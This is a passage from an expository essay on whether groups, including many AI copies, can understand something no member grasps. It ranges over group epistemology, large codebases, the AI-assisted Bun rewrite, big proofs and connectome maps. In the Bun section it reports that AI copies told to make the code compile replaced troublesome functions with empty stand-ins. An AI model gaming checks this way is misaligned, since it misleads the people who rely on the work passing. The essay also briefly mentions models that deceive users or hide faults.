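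Alexander Bird goes further. He describes a scientist, Dr N., who publishes a result in a respected journal and dies, after which everyone forgets it. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows the result because scientists could find the paper, but that a recluse who hides her results adds nothing to what the community knows. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, summarises the conditions for this kind of knowledge. The group must produce statements, have ways to filter out false ones, and use the results in its actions or further inquiries, and the relevant members must have access to those results. A well-tested catalogue could meet these conditions even if nobody remembered any of its entries.

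Jennifer Lackey replies that the community is in a position to know Dr N.'s result but doesn't know it, like someone who hasn't opened a letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. Knowing something normally makes it reasonable to act on it, and a group acts only through its members. If scientists approved a drug that depended on the result without any of them having heard of the result, they would be right only by luck. On Lackey's account, a group's belief is justified only if a significant share of the members who matter justifiably hold it, and if pooling all their evidence wouldn't undermine it.

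Povich defends Bird with an example close to the catalogue. An automated system searches old papers for results that meet the scientists' standards and finds Dr N.'s result. It passes the result to a second system, which recommends developing a drug. A scientist approves the recommendation without hearing of the result. The approval depends on the paper through a reliable process, so it isn't lucky. Povich compares the paper to a memory that someone has but isn't recalling.

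This seems right about action, but it makes knowledge rather easy to attain. Suppose one entry correctly records that a feature makes the model deceive users, while everyone at the company believes there is no such feature. Povich's defence allows the company to know about the feature and also believe that it doesn't exist. Most people would probably say the company had the information and overlooked it. Either way, the entry is of no use until a person or system finds it.

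### Whether grasping can be divided

Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2021) starts from three common requirements for understanding why something is so. One must represent it and the reasons for it, get them right, and grasp how they are related. A group can easily divide up the reasons, with each member holding a few, but grasping how they are related is harder to divide. If A knows only about the feature for the year and B knows only about the feature for faulty code, neither has grasped the connection, even if their entries are stored in the same archive.

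Boyd gives two arguments against simply adding up the members' understanding. In one, two historians have each found a genuine cause of the fall of Rome, but each rejects the other's explanation. Each understands something, yet the pair can't give a consistent account of why Rome fell. The other argument concerns voting. Suppose three copies investigate some faulty code that the network wrote, and the right explanation involves both features:

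| | The year feature was a cause | The code feature was a cause | The two caused it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Copy 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each cause, but most members reject the full explanation. So whether the group has the right explanation depends on whether it votes on the causes separately or together.

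Boyd looks instead at how the members work together. Four friends can pull a drowning man ashore with a rope although none of them could do it alone. Similarly, he suggests, a group grasps an explanation if its members hold the reasons between them and rely on one another to pursue a goal they know none of them could reach alone. In a large laboratory, teams can rely on one another without every pair of people doing so.

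Boyd's main example is a pair of garages. In one, specialists in engines, brakes and wheel alignment trust one another and pass each car along in order. In the other, equally skilled mechanics work haphazardly, hardly communicate and keep rechecking each other's work. If a noise comes from a combination of the brakes and the alignment, the first garage can find the cause and explain it to the owner. The mechanics at the second may stop the noise without being able to say what caused it. Boyd concludes that the well-run garage understands the repair, although no single mechanic there does.

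The example is persuasive, but it seems to depend more on communication than on trust. Rechecking would improve a catalogue written by AI copies, even though it is a nuisance in a garage. The rope comparison may also mislead, because the friends' pulls add up automatically, while someone or something has to put two halves of an explanation together.

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, holds that understanding consists of having enough of the right abilities, such as explaining something in new words or recovering from a mistake. This lets him avoid defining grasping. In his view, the abilities belong to the group if people can explain and predict its behaviour better by treating it as a single agent with beliefs, aims and methods than by talking about its members.

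Delarivière imagines several groups taking the same exam. In one class, each student adds their own answers to the paper, and the result is too disjointed to be the work of one mind. Another class submits the answers that most of its students agree on, so its paper is coherent, but "the class thinks" is only shorthand for what most of the students think. In a third case, every inhabitant of a planet plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet gives an expert's answers, and nobody could explain them from the inhabitants' own opinions, which play no direct part. Delarivière argues that anyone who credits the expert with understanding, but not the planet, has to identify the relevant difference. He doesn't claim that any real group has this kind of understanding.

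Between these extremes, the answer depends on how complicated the process is that turns the members' contributions into the group's result. If one student does all the theory questions and another does all the exercises, it's easy to say who understood what. But if the students work out their answers through long exchanges in which every contribution changes the others, there may be no simple way to divide the credit.

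Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, see no need for collective minds. They argue that "the community understands" should be used loosely to mean that at least one member understands, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this in accordance with its norms. So it can be acceptable to say that astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543, because Copernicus did, even though few of his colleagues accepted his theory. Khalifa and Goldberg discuss only whole scientific communities, not small groups such as laboratories. But if the same rule applied to the AI copies, and none of them understood the network, it would be wrong to say that the group did, even loosely.

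### Bringing the *Palau* to anchor

The best-known real example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship he called the *Palau*. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how the ship lost steam power while entering harbour. The crew could barely steer and could not stop quickly, but they brought the ship safely to anchor. Hutchins argues that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the navigator, could have done this alone.

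The ship had also lost its gyrocompass, which normally gave the direction of landmarks relative to true north. For every sighting, the navigation team now had to add four numbers:

true bearing = bearing from the bow + magnetic compass heading + correction for the ship's own magnetism + correction for the difference between magnetic and true north

If the four figures were 40, 10, 2 and 14 degrees, for example, the true bearing would be 66 degrees. The sum is easy, but the team had to do it repeatedly, under pressure, while the ship moved. Two members kept changing how they divided the arithmetic, and after dozens of sightings they settled into an efficient routine. Hutchins reports that nobody planned this routine and that the team was using it before any member recognised it.

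That is strong evidence that a group can do, and even discover, something that no member could alone, but weaker evidence of a group mind. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that saying a group solved a problem need only mean that several agents brought about the result, whether or not one of them could have done it alone. For example, four friends can pull a man ashore together without the group being a fifth agent that also pulls.

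The *Palau* is also an easier case than the catalogue. The group was necessary because there was so little time. An experienced navigator with an hour to spare could probably have followed every step of the team's calculations. But even with plenty of time, a copy couldn't consider the whole catalogue at once.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument about whether a whole can understand what its parts don't. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an enormous rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which Chinese readers take for sensible answers. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of the conversation, so Searle concludes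 that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that the man's head could contain a second mind that understands Chinese, although he doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this.

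The systems reply is right that a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. For example, some people understand Chinese though none of their neurons does. That doesn't show that the room understands, so defenders of the reply need a further argument, such as Delarivière's appeal to abilities. Searle would reject that argument too, because he already grants that the room can answer questions as well as a Chinese speaker and still denies that it understands.

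A group whose members each understand their own part is different from Searle's room. Imagine 10,000 human specialists write the catalogue. They know what their own entries mean, but not how all the entries fit together. Suppose one of them memorises everyone else's work, as Searle's man memorises the rules. Unlike him, she knows what she is memorising, so she might start to see connections, or she might end up like the student who could only recite a proof. Searle's answer therefore gives no reason to think that such a group can't understand the network, but the systems reply doesn't show that it can.

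If Searle's argument is right, an AI copy doesn't understand even the entries it wrote, so the group has no understanding to combine. *Can Collaborative Groups Think?* similarly says that the information computers handle has meaning only for the people who set them up or use them. On an account that defines understanding by abilities, however, a copy that can explain an entry, test it and apply it to new cases understands it as far as anyone does.

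### One catalogue in three arrangements

Suppose that 10,000 copies have finished a catalogue of 34 million correct entries, and that no copy has seen more than its own 3,400. The company could switch the copies off and keep only the archive. It could leave them on, so that they can answer each other's questions. Or it could switch them off and let one person consult the archive with a search tool. The philosophers above don't discuss this case, but their views seem to imply the following:

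| View | Archive only | Copies still working | One reader with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group knows what most members know | Nobody is left to know anything | The group knows almost none of the entries | She knows what she has read |
| Gilbert | No joint commitment remains | The group can believe the entries if the copies commit to them together | One person isn't a group |
| Bird | Whoever keeps and uses the archive can know every entry | The group knows every entry | Her community can know entries that she hasn't read |
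| Lackey | People are only in a position to know | The group knows an entry only if enough of the relevant copies justifiably believe it | She is in a position to know the rest |
| Boyd | No understanding | The group may understand, if the copies rely on one another | Any understanding is hers |
| Delarivière | No understanding | The group may understand, if it acts like one expert | She understands as much as she can explain and use |

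On Bird's view, whether the archive counts as group knowledge depends on who is left. The scientific community outlived Dr N., but if the copies were the whole group, no group remains once they are switched off, and the company would have to be the knower. Hiller and Randall, in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, agree that a group can know what no member knows, but they say this depends on whether the group's structure for handling knowledge is working properly. A company might meet this condition if it regularly searches the archive before making decisions, but presumably not if it has stored the archive and forgotten about it.

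If the copies stay on, it matters how they answer questions. When someone asks what a feature responds to, the group can forward the question to the copy that wrote the entry. That copy understands the answer, and the others only pass messages. A question about what would happen if someone suppressed the "Texas" feature might be different. A hundred copies could report the effects on their own features, others could work out what those effects would change, and the group might correct its answer several times before settling on one. If no copy could explain the whole answer but the group could defend it and revise it when challenged, that would be a good case for collective understanding.

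Even this group might fail one of the five tests of understanding, giving a short overview of the network. To pass, the copies would have to produce a summary through their exchanges, and a useful summary would be short enough for a single copy to read. So this part of understanding can't stay spread across the group, unlike the ability to trace millions of effects.

Like the man in Searle's room, the reader with the search tool answers questions with the help of an enormous book, but unlike him, she can understand the entries she reads. Some philosophers hold that a notebook can become part of a person's memory if that person uses it constantly and trusts it. A very fast search tool might count too, in which case the reader would know far more of the catalogue than she had read. She would still have to see the connections between entries herself, and she could connect only as many entries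 as she could think about at once.

### How copies differ from colleagues

The mechanics in Boyd's garage rely on each other because they have different skills. The AI copies all have the same skills, so any of them could have written any entry, and they rely on each other only because each can take in so little of the catalogue. Their similarity makes their work easier to combine, because a copy reading another's entry has the same vocabulary and background knowledge. But their errors are also likely to be similar, and the group has no specialist who might notice what the others have all missed.

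The company can also restart the copies, which nobody can do with Dr N, so the distinction between an archive and a working group seems less clear. People say that a sleeping surgeon understands surgery, because she can wake up and operate. If the company could have all 10,000 copies running again within a minute, perhaps the group still had its understanding while it was stopped.

The comparison fails if the copies have no lasting memory of their work. The surgeon's training changed her brain, and those changes remain when she wakes up. Writing entries doesn't change a copy's weights, so it remembers the work only while it is processing the text of that work. When it restarts without that text, it has the general skills it started with and has to read its own entries as if another copy had written them. The 10,000 restarted copies could learn to work together as the original group did, but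 they would have to rebuild any understanding that depended on the earlier exchanges.

The company could save each copy's working text and reload it, or train the model further on the catalogue. Reloading the text would bring back something much closer to the old group. Further training might give every copy some knowledge of the whole catalogue, and if it worked well enough, each copy might understand the network by itself. If the company does neither, the records matter more than which copies wrote them. The records would need to include failed tests, rejected descriptions and the reasons for each correction, because a copy that has only the final entries can't tell why the group settled on them.

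A discovery by one copy is no use to the others until it reaches them. So it doesn't help much to object that the copies are a single AI model running in many places rather than a group. If the model counts as one individual, most of its thoughts are never brought together.

Even if the group understands the network, a person who asks it a question is in the same position as E. She may learn something true from a group that understands why it is true, but she can check only the part of the explanation she can follow.

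## Large codebases that no one person understands

People already depend on programs that nobody knows in full. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the Linux kernel as an example of something gigantic but still understandable. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, and it has since grown to about 40 million lines. Reading it at one line per second for 2,000 hours a year would take five and a half years, and programmers make tens of thousands of changes to it every year.

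Google's code is far bigger. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports about 2 billion lines in 9 million source files, which would take the same reader nearly 280 years to read. Most of the code kept working even though, on a typical workday, engineers made 16,000 changes to it and automated systems made another 24,000.

### Dividing a program so that people can ignore most of it

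David Parnas gave the classic account of how this is possible in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a small program that makes an index from a list of titles. For each title, it produces every rotation of the words, so "Origin of Species" also appears as "of Species Origin" and "Species Origin of". It then sorts the results alphabetically.

The obvious design has one module for each step, such as reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But these modules all work directly on the same stored text, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to change nearly all of them. Parnas preferred to give each module one decision that might change later, and to hide that decision from the others. In his design, only one module deals with how the text is stored. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of title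 5.

A module's interface is the set of requests it accepts and what it returns for each. A programmer can learn a one-page interface and ignore the thousands of lines behind it. A specification describes what the module should do, and tests run the module to check that it does. At Google, almost every change triggers an automatic rebuild of the code that depends on it. The version history shows who last changed a line, when, and usually why. If none of this helps, a programmer can ask someone. Google's directories have owners who approve changes, and the Linux kernel includes a file listing the people responsible for each part.

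People can work on a small part of a large codebase while knowing very little about the rest, but the boundaries between parts are a weak point. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a mistake at one such boundary. A program on the ground calculated the effect of the spacecraft's thruster firings in pound-force seconds. Both this program and the navigation software did their arithmetic correctly, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton seconds and so underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft reached Mars at an altitude of about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226, too low to survive.

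The specification for the file passed between the two programs called for metric units, but nobody had properly checked the file against it. A catalogue of features could have the same problem. One entry might correctly record that a feature passes on the size of a number, and another that a second feature reads it, without either giving the scale.

### Naur's theory in the programmers' heads

The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) thought that even good code and documentation leave out the most important part of a program. He argued that programming is mainly building a theory, and that the program text is secondary. He used "theory" to mean insight into the matter at hand that lets a person act intelligently and explain what she is doing. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the activity it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to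 change it to meet a new demand.

Naur's main evidence in *Programming as Theory Building* is a case involving two teams. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and it worked well. Group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language on a different machine. Group B was highly motivated, and group A gave them the full program text, extensive documentation and personal advice.

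Group B proposed its extensions, and group A reviewed them. In several major cases, group B ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The members of group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. Years afterwards, members of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

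Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. This is a lot to conclude from one case, told by someone with a view to defend. Group B may simply have been less skilled, or may have needed more time. But the case fits the distinction between looking something up and understanding it. Group B had the equivalent of a complete, readable and correct catalogue, as well as its authors' advice, and still didn't see which entries mattered for the job.

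### Losing the people who know

A software project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project stalled. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular open-source projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). They used the version history to identify each file's authors, then removed the most important authors one at a time until more than half the files had no author left. About 65 per cent of the projects had a truck factor of one or two. The Linux kernel's was 57, which is high for a project but a small fraction of the thousands of people who have contributed to it.

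In a follow-up study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino and colleagues found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their core developers. New core developers took over in 128 of these, or 41 per cent.

Most of the projects didn't recover, as Naur would expect, although some may have stopped because nobody needed them any more. But 128 did recover, so a program can outlive its original team more often than his argument suggests. The new maintainers mostly stepped in because they used the software themselves, so they had probably learned a lot about it from running it as well as from reading it. Someone trying to understand a network from its catalogue could also run the network.

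### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

AI can now produce a large program faster than anyone can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented case. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must free memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. In Rust, another language, automatic checks catch many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used.

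Sumner asked Claude to translate 535,496 lines in 1,448 files almost mechanically, keeping the same structure so that people who knew the old code would recognise the new code. He spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide. Claude also recorded how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

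For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code. Two others saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and tried to find reasons it was wrong. A fourth applied the corrections. The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because the copies interfered with each other's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He usually dealt with these problems by changing the workflow's instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

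The main evidence that the result was correct came from Bun's existing tests. They were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. When the new code first went through the automated test system, 972 test files failed. By 14 May 2026 everything passed on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that the copies hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. He puts the cost at about $165,000, and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

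People read much less of the code than the tests covered. Sumner read the translation rules, watched the workflows, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and compared a lot of the new code with the old code himself, though he doesn't say how much. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second would take 280 hours, which is longer than 11 days (264 hours).

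The developer Liu (2026) worries that an engineer fixing a strange fault six months later will face 6,755 recorded changes that no human has fully read. Liu describes the result as a system that no one has ever truly understood. That seems too strong, because Sumner and his team understood the old version, and the new one has the same structure. In Naur's terms, the translation replaced the text and kept most of the theory. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, accordingly lists an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust set of tests among the conditions for repeating the rewrite.

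Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun project, attacks the reliance on tests in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Kelley points out that the same tests had missed many bugs in the old code, and asks why they should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed new code. Testing was somewhat easier this time, since the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, and the AI reviewers could compare the two directly. But Kelley is right that code that passed the tests could still contain many mistakes.

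### What went wrong afterwards

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in the build that developers use for debugging. One of these statements contained a step that the program needed, so the build that users received didn't work. The writer and both reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may have shared a blind spot.

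Another fault was plainly marked in the code. One copy had temporarily set a limit to 64 and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the proper value, but nobody did. As a result, the number of file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects ran into that lower limit. This also exposed an old counting mistake that Claude had carried over from the Zig code.

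The new version also has advantages. In Sumner's test, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, and the new one used 0.6. Prisma, a company that runs other people's programs, had memory leaks and lost database connections with the old version, and reports that the new one handled the same situations perfectly. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the installed program and finding the names of 563 Rust source files.

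The Bun team announced the first full release of the Rust version in *Bun 1.4* on 20 August 2026. Two weeks later, Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* listed 15 fixes for things that worked before 1.4.0 and then broke. For instance, requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early. Bun says version 1.4 also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features, so it's unclear how many of the 15 came from the translation. Liu's six months don't end until November, so there is still little evidence on whether people can maintain the code over the long term.

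### Whether developers understand code that AI wrote for them

Sumner had years of experience with Bun before Claude translated it. Most people who use AI to write code know less about the result, and experiments suggest they may not learn much from it.

In a randomised trial at Anthropic, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

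Yunhan Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied work on existing code, a closer parallel to the catalogue. Eighteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program, with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. They worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but did not understand the program any better.

Both experiments were small and short, and people might catch up over months of working with the same code. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that reading finished catalogue entries would teach people as much as working out a few circuits themselves. They also show that passing tests is poor evidence that whoever submitted the code understands it.

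AI may be better placed than people to recover what a dead project's programmers knew. The essay *Holding A Theory* argues that a program preserves some of its programmers' theory in traces, such as the way its parts refer to each other. On this view, a language model is unusually good at following these traces, but it lacks a theory of the program and so tends to extend it in odd ways, much like Naur's group B. Claude's translation of Bun relied mostly on following traces.

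### How far a trained network resembles a large program

People can usually state the purpose of a program and of each of its parts. The investigators of the Mars failure could tell which program was at fault because a specification named the units. The parts of a network have no such specification, so researchers can't look up which weights are useful and which are only interference. AI companies do write documents about how their models should behave, and training rewards certain answers, but these specify the model's output rather than the purpose of any particular feature.

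The difference in structure between software and networks is just as important. Programmers draw boundaries so that a change on one side doesn't affect the other, but training doesn't favor such boundaries unless they happen to improve the network's answers. Features share neurons, and the effects of a change can spread across the network. A catalogue could group features into modules afterwards, but readers could ignore a module's insides only if the effects of changes there stayed within the module. Networks trained with very few connections come closer to this. Software isn't perfectly modular either, as NASA found, but it has boundaries from the start, and programmers can repair them when they fail.

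A neural network has no close equivalent of a codebase's version history. A company can save copies of a network throughout training and keep the training data, so researchers can find out roughly when a feature appeared. But they won't find written reasons for the change, like those programmers record when they edit a line of code.

Naur's group B could consult group A, which could spot a bad idea at once. Researchers studying a large trained network have no such group to ask, because no one has ever had the theory of the network, including the people who trained it. They would have to form that theory for the first time, so a catalogue would have to be more than a record of what the network's designers knew.

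Testing is a more encouraging part of the comparison, because a network can serve as the standard for its catalogue, as the old version of Bun did for the new one. AI copies can put a handmade version of a circuit into the network, as Olah's team did, and check on as many inputs as practical whether the network's outputs change. If they stay the same, that would be good evidence that the translation is faithful, at least on those inputs. But it wouldn't show whether the original was any good. Claude's translation of Bun preserved an old counting mistake, and a perfect translation of a network would likewise preserve any dangerous behavior.

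Networks are also easier to experiment on than many large programs. Programmers can inspect and change a program's internal values too, but a large service may run on thousands of machines at once, and a fault that depends on the exact timing of messages between them can vanish when someone tries to reproduce it. A language model produces each word through a fixed series of calculations, so researchers can repeat the series with one value changed, and the only other source of variation is tiny rounding differences. They can do this a million times without affecting any users.

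A trained network also stays the same until someone trains it further, whereas Naur's compiler decayed because people kept changing it without understanding its design. Readers of a catalogue who only want to know what a network does may need less of a theory than a team that has to extend a program. This advantage lasts only while the network is in use, and AI companies often replace their networks within months. Linux programmers can apply most of what they know about one version to the next, but a catalogue's readers may not be able to do so when a network is replaced.

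Software teams also have an advantage that has little to do with understanding. They release programs they know contain mistakes, users report what breaks, and the team fixes it, as Bun's team did with all 19 faults. This works well when a fault is noticeable and someone can repair the damage, but it would work much less well for a model that hid its faults from its users.

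## Proofs and sciences that no one person knows in full

Unlike a program, which can still be useful with a few faults, a whole proof can become worthless because of one false step. Mathematicians have nevertheless accepted theorems whose proofs nobody has read from beginning to end, and biologists have drawn complete maps of nervous systems that nobody could memorise. How much people can get from such a proof or map without knowing all of it depends a lot on how its parts fit together.

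### The four-colour theorem

In 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved this in 1976, using a computer for much of the work.

Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours, and takes one with as few countries as possible. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, one of the neighbours could absorb it. The new map would have fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. The original map would then need only four colours, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if they can rule it out in this way.

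Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible arrangements such that every candidate for the smallest five-colour map contained at least one of them. Their first list had nearly 2,000 arrangements, and they later cut it to just under 1,500. The computer spent about 1,200 hours showing that the arrangements were reducible. People showed by hand, over hundreds of pages, that no candidate could avoid them all. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

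The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts this as a proof has changed what "proof" means. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, which meant going through all of it and seeing that each step followed. Nobody can do that with 1,200 hours of calculation. People believe the result because they believe the computer is reliable, and their evidence for that comes from experience, as it does for a telescope. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

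Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that ordinary proofs had always depended on experience too, since anyone who does a long calculation on paper trusts their memory and their arithmetic. These seem to be good reasons to accept that the theorem had been proved, but they don't address the separate complaint that the proof gives little idea of why four colours are enough.

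Later work made the proof more certain but did little to address that complaint. In the 1990s, four other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier then wrote the whole argument, including the computer's part, in a language that lets a program check every logical step. *Programs and Proofs* (Wang, 2026) dates this verification to 2005. Anyone who doubts the theorem now has to doubt one fairly small checking program, which people have tested on many other proofs.

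Olah compared AI-automated interpretability with this theorem to make a point about aesthetics, but he was more worried about having to trust the AI. He expected that there would be clever ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He was more comfortable with AI speeding up the work while people still verify the important parts.

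The four-colour proof is better understood than the catalogue would be. Mathematicians understand the plan of the proof because Appel and Haken devised it. They also know that each arrangement is reducible, which is all the argument needs from it, so 1,500 separate results combine into one short conclusion. The catalogue's 34 million entries would describe 34 million different things, and no plan exists for combining them.

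### The classification of finite simple groups

The proof of the classification theorem for finite simple groups is much longer and depends more on people. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another gives a member of the group, and every one can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem lists every finite simple group. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) summarises the list as two basic families, 16 more complicated ones and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ members.

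The hard part was proving that the list is complete. About 100 mathematicians did this in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Some people put the total closer to 10,000 pages, according to a 2015 article in Scientific American.

The project's leaders declared it finished in the early 1980s. But one large case, the quasithin groups, rested on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason had neither completed nor published. Michael Aschbacher later found that its gaps were too serious for small repairs. He and Stephen Smith wrote a new proof of the whole case and published it in 2004, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. For about 20 years, mathematicians had been citing a theorem whose proof had a large gap. The theorem turned out to be true, but only a few specialists could have noticed the gap.

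Those specialists are getting old. In 2012, the historian Alma Steingart described how their methods had spread mostly through teaching and conversation, with the published papers serving as shorthand for arguments people had already worked through together. She found that they feared what she called "uninvention", in which the papers would still be in libraries but nobody would know which ones were needed or how to fit them together. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker similarly treat the proof as a collaboration between generations in which trust and consensus play a part.

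Some mathematicians responded by writing the proof again. In *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, Thomas describes this project through Ronald Solomon, who works on it with Richard Lyons. Daniel Gorenstein, who started it with them, died before the first volume came out. Solomon, Lyons, Aschbacher and Smith also published a 350-page outline of the original proof, which gives readers the kind of overview that the catalogue's user would lack.

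In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell ask who knows the classification theorem. They conclude that any good account of the theorem's standing has to be social and can't be replaced by an account of what each mathematician knows separately. Steingart's history supports them, because the proof's trustworthiness depended partly on skill that the specialists shared and hadn't written down. If that's right, a library holding all 500 articles might not be enough to preserve the knowledge. A catalogue whose AI copies had been switched off would have the same weakness, unless the copies had recorded much more than their final entries.

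This changed in October 2026. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agents produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the most substantial one involved a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and that they used a different route. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company counted 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers, and independent experts are satisfied with the work.

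This is quite a good result for the old community, which had been right about its theorem despite many small slips. Steingart's specialists feared that people would lose both the certainty that the theorem is true and the understanding of why. With the Lean version, their successors can be sure that it's true even if every specialist dies. But reading that version at one line per second for 2,000 hours a year would take six years, so the successors would still have to learn why it's true from somewhere else.

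Most mathematicians who use the theorem have never needed to know why it is true. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019), Floris van Doorn wrote out the theorem's statement in Lean without the proof. He needed many definitions, but the statement itself takes a few lines. According to the statement, every finite simple group is on the list. To prove something about all of these groups, a mathematician can go through the list without reading the 15,000 pages of proof. The catalogue would not end in a statement like this, so its readers would have nothing to use in place of the entries.

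### Wiring maps of a worm and a fly

Biologists have made records that are more like the catalogue than a proof is, because they list parts and connections. In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections between them. The team spent more than ten years tracing the wiring by eye through electron microscope pictures of very thin slices of the worm.

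At that pace, an adult fruit fly's brain would have taken over 4,000 years to map. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of one in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. AI did nearly all of the tracing of neurons through the pictures, and software located the connections. People then corrected the tracing, which took about 33 person-years, or just under half an hour per neuron. If each of the catalogue's 34 million entries needed as much human correction as a fly neuron, the total would be about 8,000 person-years.

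The worm's wiring map helped Martin Chalfie and colleagues identify the neurons that make the worm back away from a light touch, which they confirmed by killing neurons with a laser. The map has been much less useful for predicting activity across the whole nervous system. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated worm neurons one at a time and found that other neurons often responded differently from what models based on the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that affect distant neurons they aren't wired to. The map also doesn't show how strong a connection is, or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits.

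The fly's map has been more useful for some questions. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of the whole brain in which every neuron followed the same simple rule, and the number of contacts between two neurons set the strength of their connection. When they simulated the taste of sugar, the model predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and most of the predictions they tested were right. But feeding uses a fairly short path from the senses to the muscles. The model also left out slower chemical signals, so it isn't suited to explaining how hunger changes a fly's behavior.

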